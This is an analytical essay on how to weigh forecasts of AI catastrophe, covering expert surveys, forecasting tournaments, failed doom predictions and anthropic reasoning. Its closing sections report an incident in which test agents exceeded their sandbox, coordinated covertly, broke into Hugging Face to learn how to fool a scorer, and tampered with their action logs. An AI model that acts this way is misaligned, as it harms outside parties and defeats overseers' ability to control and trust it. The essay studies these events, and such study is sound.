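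Moods can make someone's estimate of the risk swing back and forth more often than a coherent person should expect. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems oddly specific. One of his readers calculated a limit on such swings. A coherent person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% can give at most a 2/3 chance to reaching 30%, and from there at most a 7/8 chance to returning to 20%. She can therefore give at most about a half-percent chance to rising and falling this way ten times.

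Economists have a related test, which *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) applies to series of forecasts. If a person updates correctly, the movement in her beliefs equals, on average, the reduction in her uncertainty. An estimate that keeps going from 20% to 30% and back moves a lot without becoming more certain. One such series could be chance, but the same pattern across many of a person's forecasts would suggest that something other than evidence is moving them. Carlsmith mentions a milder explanation from the researcher Katja Grace, that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that part changes from day to day. In that case, an average over many days may be a better estimate than one made just after trying a new model.

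People can also guard against distortion by writing down beforehand what they expect the next model to do and how far each result would move them, as rivals do when they agree on a precursor. If the model then does what they expected and they are still far more frightened than they had planned to be, either the plan or the fear is wrong. Carlsmith warns against automatically assuming that the plan is right. He more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after publishing it, although he should have given such an increase less than a 50% chance. He says he may have seen enough worrying evidence in the meantime to explain the change, or the first number may have been a mistake. He thinks people in his position should say "oops" and move to whatever estimate now seems right.

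## When a forecaster's statement is itself evidence

Carlsmith trusts his later self because he will have seen more by then, and people trust other forecasters for the same reason. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Like Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, the interview is a past event, so it can count as evidence even under the weak historical rule.

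The strength of Hinton's statement as evidence depends on the ratio between two probabilities: that he would say this if catastrophe is coming, and that he would say it if it isn't. These can differ only if something connects the danger to what he says. For example, today's models may already show signs of what later ones will do, and researchers may read those signs better than the public does. Researchers would then predict catastrophe more often if it is coming. If there are no signs yet, they will predict it equally often either way, and the ratio is 1 however eminent they are. Hinton added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", which is a reason to keep the ratio close to 1.

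A forecaster's motives also affect how much their statement counts as evidence. A sceptic may think that company bosses talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and would do so whether or not the danger was real. This explanation works less well for Jacob Coxon, who resigned in the same week after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right, because many sincere people have wrongly predicted the end of the world.

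The strength of a forecast as evidence also depends on how the listener came to hear of it. Suppose each researcher has a 15% chance of predicting doom if it is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. If the listener picks one researcher at random and he predicts doom, the likelihood ratio is 3. But a journalist who searches among a thousand researchers for one who predicts doom is almost certain to find one whether or not doom is coming. The report that a researcher predicted doom is then almost no evidence, although the share of researchers who predict it may be evidence.

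### Ten experts or one argument

Suppose someone puts doom at 1% and hears a prediction of doom with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds go from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. If ten experts had each reached the same conclusion independently, her odds would be

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3^{10} = \frac{59{,}049}{99}$$

or more than 99%. But if nine of the ten are repeating the first one's argument without checking it, they would have repeated it whether or not it was sound, and she should stay at about 3%. Most real groups lie somewhere in between. If her ten experts are worth three independent ones, she should go to about 21%.

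The warnings of September 2026 came from a group of this kind. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". As the headline indicates, the pioneers were backing up Coxon's earlier warning, so it means little that they all spoke at about the same time. People who work on AI safety have also read the same arguments for years. Their warnings are still partly independent, because employees of different companies see different unreleased models, and what they have seen is the most valuable part of their testimony. Coxon also says that executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press. Listeners have only his word for this, but if he is right, public statements understate how worried insiders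 are.

Shared arguments can also lead a person to count the same evidence twice. Suppose she reads an argument for doom, checks every step and gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. She then learns that ten experts expect doom because they read the same argument. She can't multiply her odds again for their agreement, since an argument that good would have persuaded them whether or not doom was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a forecaster's judgement adds nothing to the reasons behind it, and they are right for a listener in her position.

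Most listeners can't check every step of an argument. A listener who doesn't understand a technical part might give the argument a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, in case that part is wrong. Hearing that experts have checked it can raise the ratio towards 3, but not above, because 3 is what she would give a sound argument. She also needs to know how many experts examined the argument and rejected it.

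A forecaster's own prediction is not evidence to her. She based it on what she already knew, and the same knowledge and reasoning would have produced the same number whether or not a catastrophe was coming. If she treated it as another expert's opinion, she would have to raise her estimate, treat the higher number as new evidence, and repeat this until she was certain. An old forecast can be evidence to her, though, if she has forgotten her reasons for it. Two people can get into the same loop if each becomes more worried because the other has. Forecasters can help prevent this by publishing two numbers, one based on their own reasoning and one that also takes other people's opinions into account.

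### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to find out what happens when forecasters with different views exchange their reasons. Superforecasters have an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other risks.

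Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes a forecasting exercise in which participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and finally showed everyone other groups' arguments. Participants could change their forecasts after each stage.

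The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly forecasting human extinction, so they also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes this method, called reciprocal scoring, for questions that nobody can score in time. It gives people a reason to think carefully about how a sensible person would answer. But if a whole group shares a mistake, the method rewards people for predicting that mistake.

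The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The gap was widest for AI. It gives the medians for extinction through AI as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

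Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuasive arguments. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people start with the same prior, and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their probabilities must be equal. This is because each person's probability is evidence to the other. The forecasters could have kept disagreeing because they had different priors or thought their opponents less rational than themselves.

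Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation: participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. This fits the explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger comes late, since people who believe that would also make ordinary forecasts for the near future.

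Several features of the tournament make its forecasts weaker evidence than they look. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had reused Carlsmith's model with their own numbers. The superforecasters had problems too. Another participant, apparently one of them, described a teammate who said that humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world.

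People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. A forecast from someone who expects catastrophe from every technology reflects their general outlook more than it reflects anything about AI, so it is weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1, than a forecast from someone who worries only about AI.

How a question is asked can affect the answer more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants were less easily swayed by such changes because they were used to thinking about probabilities. That is plausible, but the public's median estimates differed by a factor of 750,000,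 so even a much smaller effect could change an estimate severalfold.

### What larger groups say

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of AI experts, whose forecasts mostly fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability as 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses fast enough to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be disagreement about how capable AI will become.

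AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much larger number of researchers four times since 2016. It conducted the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and that about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 people after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Their median probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

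The previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers and found a median of only 5% on this question. The median then doubled in about a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Median |
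|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, at any time | 10% |

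The researchers' question covers more outcomes than the others and has no deadline, so their higher figure doesn't show that they are more worried than the panel.

The 10% who replied may not resemble the 90% who didn't. Half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, about a third of all those invited hold it. The survey could also understate how many hold it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, who now publish less. Self-selection is extreme among people who choose to attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience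 at Harvard gave a median between 40% and 60% on a similar question before the event began.

A large sample doesn't cure shared mistakes. If the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the opinions of *n* researchers is only as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.2, the 1,580 researchers are worth about five. Researchers read the same papers and hear the same public debate, so a correlation of that size wouldn't be surprising.

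The researchers' answers about dates also suggest that they haven't thought every question through. They gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, asks what a non-expert should do with the latest survey, in which a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He writes that people can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that this field can't agree on anything. The disagreement is itself evidence that current AI systems contain no clear sign of doom or safety that trained researchers could recognise, because such a sign would bring their answers closer together. It is therefore a reason to give any single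 expert little weight, and it also counts against extreme confidence. Someone who puts the risk at 0.001% has to believe that a quarter of the researchers gave estimates at least 25,000 times too high.

One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their low estimates of the risk are partly predictions that people will act on the warnings, and a government that cited those estimates as a reason to do nothing would remove one of the reasons they are low.

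### Do better forecasters worry less?

If the forecasters who were most accurate on short-range questions gave clearly lower or higher estimates of doom than everyone else, that would be a reason to move towards their estimates. By 2025 the tournament's organisers could check 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-range risk. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall.

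This is weak evidence that accuracy and worry are unrelated, because most of the 38 questions couldn't have revealed a connection. They covered topics like the price of green hydrogen and the use of nuclear weapons. The participants most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed about the near future, so the results could hardly show that one group was more accurate.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. Four questions covered AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%.

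Multiplying the ratios for all four questions favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But the four results aren't independent, since the rapid improvement of language models probably explains all of them, and the right ratio could be closer to the 2 to 4 that each question gives alone. The results also directly support only the experts' view of how fast AI improves, not their view of whether capable AI will kill everyone. However, the superforecasters' own estimate of extinction through AI more than quadrupled on the assumption that AGI or something similar arrives by 2070, so their underestimate of progress is a reason to think their 0.38% was too low.

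They have since changed their minds about how fast AI is advancing. In spring 2026, the panel estimated when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The tournament also provides some support for relying on the historical record. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, each did at least as well as the typical participant. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. But a no-change rule can't predict a first catastrophe, and it would have been badly wrong about the AI tests.

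### Predictions of disaster that failed

Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s is a standard example of a doom prediction that failed. In 1980 he accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon, who expected raw materials to become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would rise by 1990. The prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. These two failures are good reason to give less weight to Ehrlich's later forecasts about resources, because the later forecasts came from the same theory as the failed ones.

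Failed predictions are much weaker evidence about a theory of AI proposed by other people, but they still matter because they show how often people predict disaster when none is coming. Suppose experts issue warnings before 90% of disasters. If they also issue them 30% of the time when no disaster follows, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they issue them 90% of the time when no disaster follows, the ratio is 1, and people can ignore the warnings even though nearly every disaster had one.

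Every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong, as sceptics sometimes point out, but nobody would be left to record a correct one. Because of this observation selection effect, the record can't show that extinction is improbable, though it does show that people often predict the end of the world without good reason, which lowers the weight of the next prediction. Predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem, because people survive to record the correct ones, such as engineers' warnings about the Challenger launch. Deciding whether a warning about AI belongs with theirs or with Ehrlich's raises the reference class problem again.

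The record of predictions about AI itself is mostly about dates. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Forecasters in every period tended to put it about 15 to 25 years ahead. This suggests that the dates had little to do with the state of the technology and so were poor evidence of when AI would come. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that this result came from a mistake in reading a spreadsheet, and they agreed. People still cite the mistaken result as a reason to ignore experts.

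*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it describes events almost month by month. Early in 2026, its authors compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened and judged that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as they predicted, while most of their other predictions for 2025 were on schedule. At that speed, something the scenario places two years after publication would take about three. Forecasters who grade themselves may be generous, but these did acknowledge that progress was slower than they predicted.

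*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, while the tournament's superforecasters predicted slower progress. So far, the record gives no simple reason to trust either the worried forecasters or the calm ones. It also can't confirm the most frightening part of *AI 2027*, an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone, because the scenario would be just as likely to get the early progress roughly right if it were wrong about what AI will do with power.

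### When nothing happens after a warning

In *Against the generalized anti-caution argument*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends people whose warnings seem to have failed. He imagines a doctor who advises against taking an untested drug. The patient takes 100 mg and is fine. The doctor warns against going higher, but 250 mg and then 500 mg are safe too. The patient calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" isn't a failed prediction when the thing doesn't happen now.

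He thinks critics of AI safety make the patient's mistake. They say that campaigners worried about models trained with 10^23 computing operations, then 10^24, and now 10^25, and were wrong each time. People use the same reasoning about Russia's threats of nuclear war, which it didn't carry out when Western countries sent Ukraine more powerful weapons.

The doctor should usually lose some credibility after the patient survives, even though Alexander is right that a safe step doesn't prove the next one safe. How much he loses depends on how strong his warnings were. Suppose a rival called each dose practically harmless. If the doctor gave each of the first three doses a 10% chance of killing the patient, he implied a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of surviving all three. The likelihood ratio between him and his rival is about 0.7, so he loses little. If he gave each dose a 50% chance of killing the patient,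 the implied chance of surviving all three was only 12.5%, and the ratio is about 0.125, so he loses much more. If he said only that the drug "might" be dangerous, nobody can tell how wrong he was.

Several of Alexander's readers objected that his examples assume the point in dispute. Every drug is lethal at some dose, so the doctor was bound to be right eventually. But people disagree about whether AI becomes lethal at some level of capability. Someone who isn't sure that such a level exists should think it slightly less likely after each safe increase in capability.

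One reader's example about Russia shows how both sides can be partly right. He gave a 40% chance that the missiles no longer work, a 20% chance that Vladimir Putin would launch them only if Moscow were attacked, a 20% chance that Putin means every threat, and a 20% chance that one of the next 200 provocations, each equally likely, will make him launch. On these numbers, the first provocation has about a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war.

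Suppose 136 provocations then pass without a war. This rules out the possibility that Putin means every threat, as well as most of the provocations that could have been unlucky. The chance that any of the remaining 64 will start a war is about 10%, down from 40% for all 200 at the start, so people are right to take his threats less seriously. But the chance that the next provocation will start a war is about 0.15%, slightly more than the 0.1% that the reader gave each one at the beginning.

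Another reader thought, like Barnett and colleagues, that people who have dealt with the problems of one generation of models are better prepared for the next. If so, a warning that came too early may have given them useful time. This reasoning doesn't apply to the patient, who learned nothing from taking 500 mg that could have helped him survive 1,000 mg.

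## What the record shows up to late 2026

As of October 2026, AI has not killed a large share of humanity or taken control of the world. Sceptics treat each year without such a catastrophe as a little more evidence of safety. Some opponents reply that survival can't count as evidence, because nobody would be left to observe extinction.

### Counting safe years

Laplace's rule of succession expresses the sceptics' view. It assumes that every year carries the same unknown chance of disaster, *p*, and that at the start every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A safe year is more probable if *p* is low, so it shifts weight towards low values. After *n* safe years, the chance of disaster in the next year is the average value of *p*, weighted by how well each value predicted the safe years:

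$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people have used systems of this kind for almost four years. If we count four safe years, the rule's estimate of the chance of disaster in the next year falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

Hardly anyone thought the chance was 1/2 to begin with. Under the rule, someone who started at 1% is in the same position as a person who has already seen 98 safe years. Four more safe years lower her estimate to 1/104, or about 0.96%. On this reading the safe years are reassuring, but four are too few to change anyone's mind much, except someone who expected disaster almost immediately.

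*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the objection to doomsday preachers, who for all anyone knows may be very good at predicting catastrophe.

### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom expressed the objection mathematically. They list AI among human-made dangers but focus mainly on natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth. Nobody could find a crater less than a million years old from an asteroid 100 km wide, because the impact would have left nobody to look for it. They argue that the absence of such a crater doesn't show that these impacts are improbable. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that survivors can't observe.

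In their example, there is a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in some period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Among the worlds where humans are still alive afterwards, the share that had an eruption is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{11}$$

The true chance is 5.5 times as high as this. The factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. If this also applies to AI, four safe years are no evidence about extinction.

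Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that people should correct their estimates this way. He argues that the correction leaves out a large piece of evidence, humanity's long survival.

Suppose the geological record covers eleven periods and shows one eruption, which humans survived. The observed frequency is 1/11, and multiplying it by 5.5 would give 1/2. We can compare how well each value predicts the record, still assuming a 10% chance of surviving an eruption.

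| What happened | Probability if the chance of an eruption is 1/11 | Probability if it is 1/2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survived all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for the lower chance |
| There was one eruption, given that humans survived | 10% | 39% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher chance |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.05% | 72 to 1 for the lower chance |

The observed frequency is a good estimate despite the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe, which appears in the second row. Survivors tend to find few eruptions in their past, so a survivor who finds one should suspect that the true frequency is higher than the observed one. But a world with an even chance of an eruption in every period would almost never have survivors after eleven periods, and this outweighs the reason for suspicion.

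Thomas applies the same reasoning to events that kill everyone. A person who sees a coin land tails a thousand times should conclude that heads is very unlikely, and a person whose ancestors survived a thousand periods should likewise conclude that fatal eruptions are very unlikely.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow could compare the survivor with Sarah, who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, so she can't infer from her catch how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas answers that the comparison depends on where the net came from. If someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish, the large holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. In the same way, the fact that anyone is alive to inspect the record is evidence that fatal events are rare.

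Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and watches Earth. She could have seen humanity die out, so she can clearly learn something from seeing it survive. Jack, on Earth, can know everything she knows about Earth's history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why this should make eruptions more likely.

Thomas's argument depends on an assumption about chance that some philosophers reject. Suppose you don't know who you are or whether you live in a world of 10 people or a world of 100. Learning that you are one particular person favours the smaller world by 10 to 1. Since worlds that end early contain fewer people, this reasoning can make an early end look more probable than it would from physics alone. Thomas thinks people should trust known chances in ordinary situations. Otherwise, they couldn't give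 a fair coin a 50% chance of heads without working out how many people would exist as a result of the toss. He expects this step to be controversial, but it seems more reasonable than the alternative. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also rejects the correction, although its author was extremely uncertain about the argument.

The dispute has made little difference for AI so far. Suppose someone is undecided between a theory that gives doom a 10% chance every year and one that gives it 1%. The chance of surviving four years is 66% under the first theory and 96% under the second. If Thomas is right, four years of survival should lower her confidence in the more dangerous theory from 50% to 41%. If survival isn't evidence, she should stay at 50%. After forty safe years, Thomas's method would put her at about 2%, while the other view would still leave her at 50%.

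Thomas's argument also implies that failed doomsday prophecies are stronger evidence than their defenders allow. Surviving a predicted date is evidence that the danger on that date was low, but it is only weak evidence about a different danger in a different year.

### A danger that nobody expected yet

Four safe years are weak evidence about doom from superintelligence for a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on who would be left to observe anything. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before AI can defeat humanity, when it is "not powerful enough to kill us all", and the time after. Their theory therefore predicted survival from 2022 to 2026 about as confidently as the optimists' theories did, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

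A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed their book and put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of control through misaligned AI at 2.6%, a risk he considered appallingly high. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He objected to criticising an idea for a lack of conclusive evidence, which he called a problem with the body of evidence rather than with the idea.

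A reader couldn't see the difference and said that if there isn't enough evidence for an idea, that sounds like a problem with the idea. In reply, a defender of Harms's point imagined someone who lived before telescopes and claimed that the planets are worlds like ours and that several of them have moons. Even if the claim were true, we wouldn't expect people without telescopes to have seen the moons, so the lack of sightings is no reason to disbelieve it. A listener who gave the claim a 1% chance can stay at about 1%. If someone asks why she doesn't believe it, her most accurate answer is that her prior is low.

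A critic answered that anyone who believed the claim at that time would have been lucky rather than wise, because many equally plausible claims about the planets, such as that people live on them, were wrong. The critic is right that the example doesn't support doom. It shows only that missing evidence can't lower the probability of a theory that didn't predict it. The defender agreed that a theory would have lost support if it had predicted that every AI the size of Claude, Anthropic's model, would be obviously sociopathic.

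The critic also argued that if a leading expert writes a book and it doesn't convince readers, this counts against the thesis. It can, if a convincing book is more likely when the thesis is true. For example, if such an author would convince a careful reader 50% of the time when the thesis is true and 30% of the time when it is false, an unconvincing book has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.7. But this is evidence about how good the available arguments are, and true claims can be hard to argue for, as a true claim about planets would have been before telescopes.

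Galileo saw moons around Jupiter in 1610, once he had a telescope that could show them. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the telescope is a model that can act on its own for a long time and has an opportunity to do harm.

### Friendly, or too weak to do harm?

Bentham's Bulldog had written that existing AI models are nice and friendly, and he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training would be enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment. Harms thought that no existing AI was aligned and that models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real damage when they go wrong. He gave examples of antisocial behaviour by chatbots, including one that became a flatterer as a direct result of training on human approval.

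In a private discussion, Bentham's Bulldog conceded part of this. "It's not really that they were nice so much as that they weren't agentic," he wrote, meaning that the chatbots didn't pursue goals on their own over many steps. If so, the good behavior of 2025 chatbots is almost no evidence about doom either way, because both men had an explanation for it.

The concession also made later models a better test. If models had been friendly only because they couldn't act, their behaviour should get worse as they became able to, but it need not if training really gives them good values.

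Barnett and colleagues had also made a prediction in November 2025, when they wrote that the most plausible future risks from AI have direct precedents in existing systems, naming flattery and reward hacking. An AI hacks its reward when it gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, for example by changing the test instead of solving the problem. So they expected some cheating, and expected developers to notice and fix it.

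### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have no solution.

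Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for each other on one of OpenAI's internal services. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Later they took control of a research cluster on OpenAI's network.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its filters against hacking switched off for the tests.

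Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce them. They believed that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

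The incident includes several separate findings, and they don't all point in the same direction.

### Cheating that training had encouraged

Barnett and colleagues had predicted reward hacking, and Yudkowsky and Soares had listed a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks as evidence for their own theory. Because both sides' views fit the discovery that agents cheated, it has a likelihood ratio near 1 for the question of extinction.

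The way the cheating developed is more informative. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues had written that with AI, as with children, "You do get what you train for." This finding is consistent with their claim, since OpenAI had rewarded cheating and the resulting model cheated.

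But Yudkowsky and Soares had written that there would be no simple relationship between what developers think they are asking for and what an AI gets trained to do. The finding fits that claim too, because OpenAI didn't intend to reward cheating and found out how much it had done so only after the attack. It supports the view that training is powerful and predictable in principle, but that developers don't always know what they are training for. That should worry someone who assumed developers had this under control, but it should hardly change anyone else's view.

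### Agents that helped each other

The cooperation is harder for optimists to explain. Agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, and some pressed agents near the end of their budgets to volunteer. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was accelerating quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions but joined because they thought it would help the group.

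Yudkowsky and Soares had compared AIs to young dragons that people try to enslave. However slowly the dragons grow up, they eventually "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues dismissed the comparison because dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how their upbringing would affect them. The agents in July didn't try to harm anyone, but hundreds of separate copies sided with each other against the rules people had given them.

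OpenAI has a less alarming explanation for the unauthorised messages. It trains some agents to work in teams, and believes the messages grew out of that training. Agents may also have mistaken requests from other agents for instructions. The group was far from united, since some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to stop. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong noticed one agent that refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious.

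If cooperation on this scale by 2026 had a 40% chance under a theory that AIs tend to side with each other, and a 20% chance under the optimists' theory, the likelihood ratio is 2. A much higher ratio would be hard to defend, because team training explains so much of what happened.

### False records and readable thoughts

In the transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% sometimes succeeded, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler tampering.

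Harms had warned that training an AI to please people can make it dishonest. The tampering gives his warning some support, although in every case the investigators saw, it was meant to deceive the automated scorer, not a person. The agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They wrote openly about cheating there, which let people later work out why they had tampered.

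This openness is evidence against the possibility that the research model was already a patient schemer, hiding its aims until it could seize power. Such a model would have had good reason not to attack a well-known company over a test. Suppose a schemer had a 10% chance of behaving like this, and a model whose only aim was to pass its test had a 50% chance. Someone who had put the chance of patient scheming at 10% should then lower it to about 2%.

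That is reassuring about this model but less so about its successors, which may have read about the incident and could use similar techniques against human investigators. Even in this case, many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of it had joined the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed any. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from in a few places they marked, but a reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms.

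### The case for staying calm

Optimists can make a strong case that the incident is weak evidence about extinction. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, switched off some of their safeguards and given them tasks that may have been impossible. Of the tasks the models discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely give up, so it isn't surprising that they kept looking for a solution and tried something OpenAI didn't want.

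The agents' aim was also very narrow. OpenAI said early on that the agents weren't acting with malicious intent, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because the agents made so little effort to hide from people.

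On this view, the incident is the kind of failure that makes technology safer. It happened while the models were still too weak to do lasting damage, and it exposed faults in OpenAI's training and network that the company can now repair. The summer of 2026 looks a lot like the middle range in which Barnett and colleagues expected developers to correct such problems.

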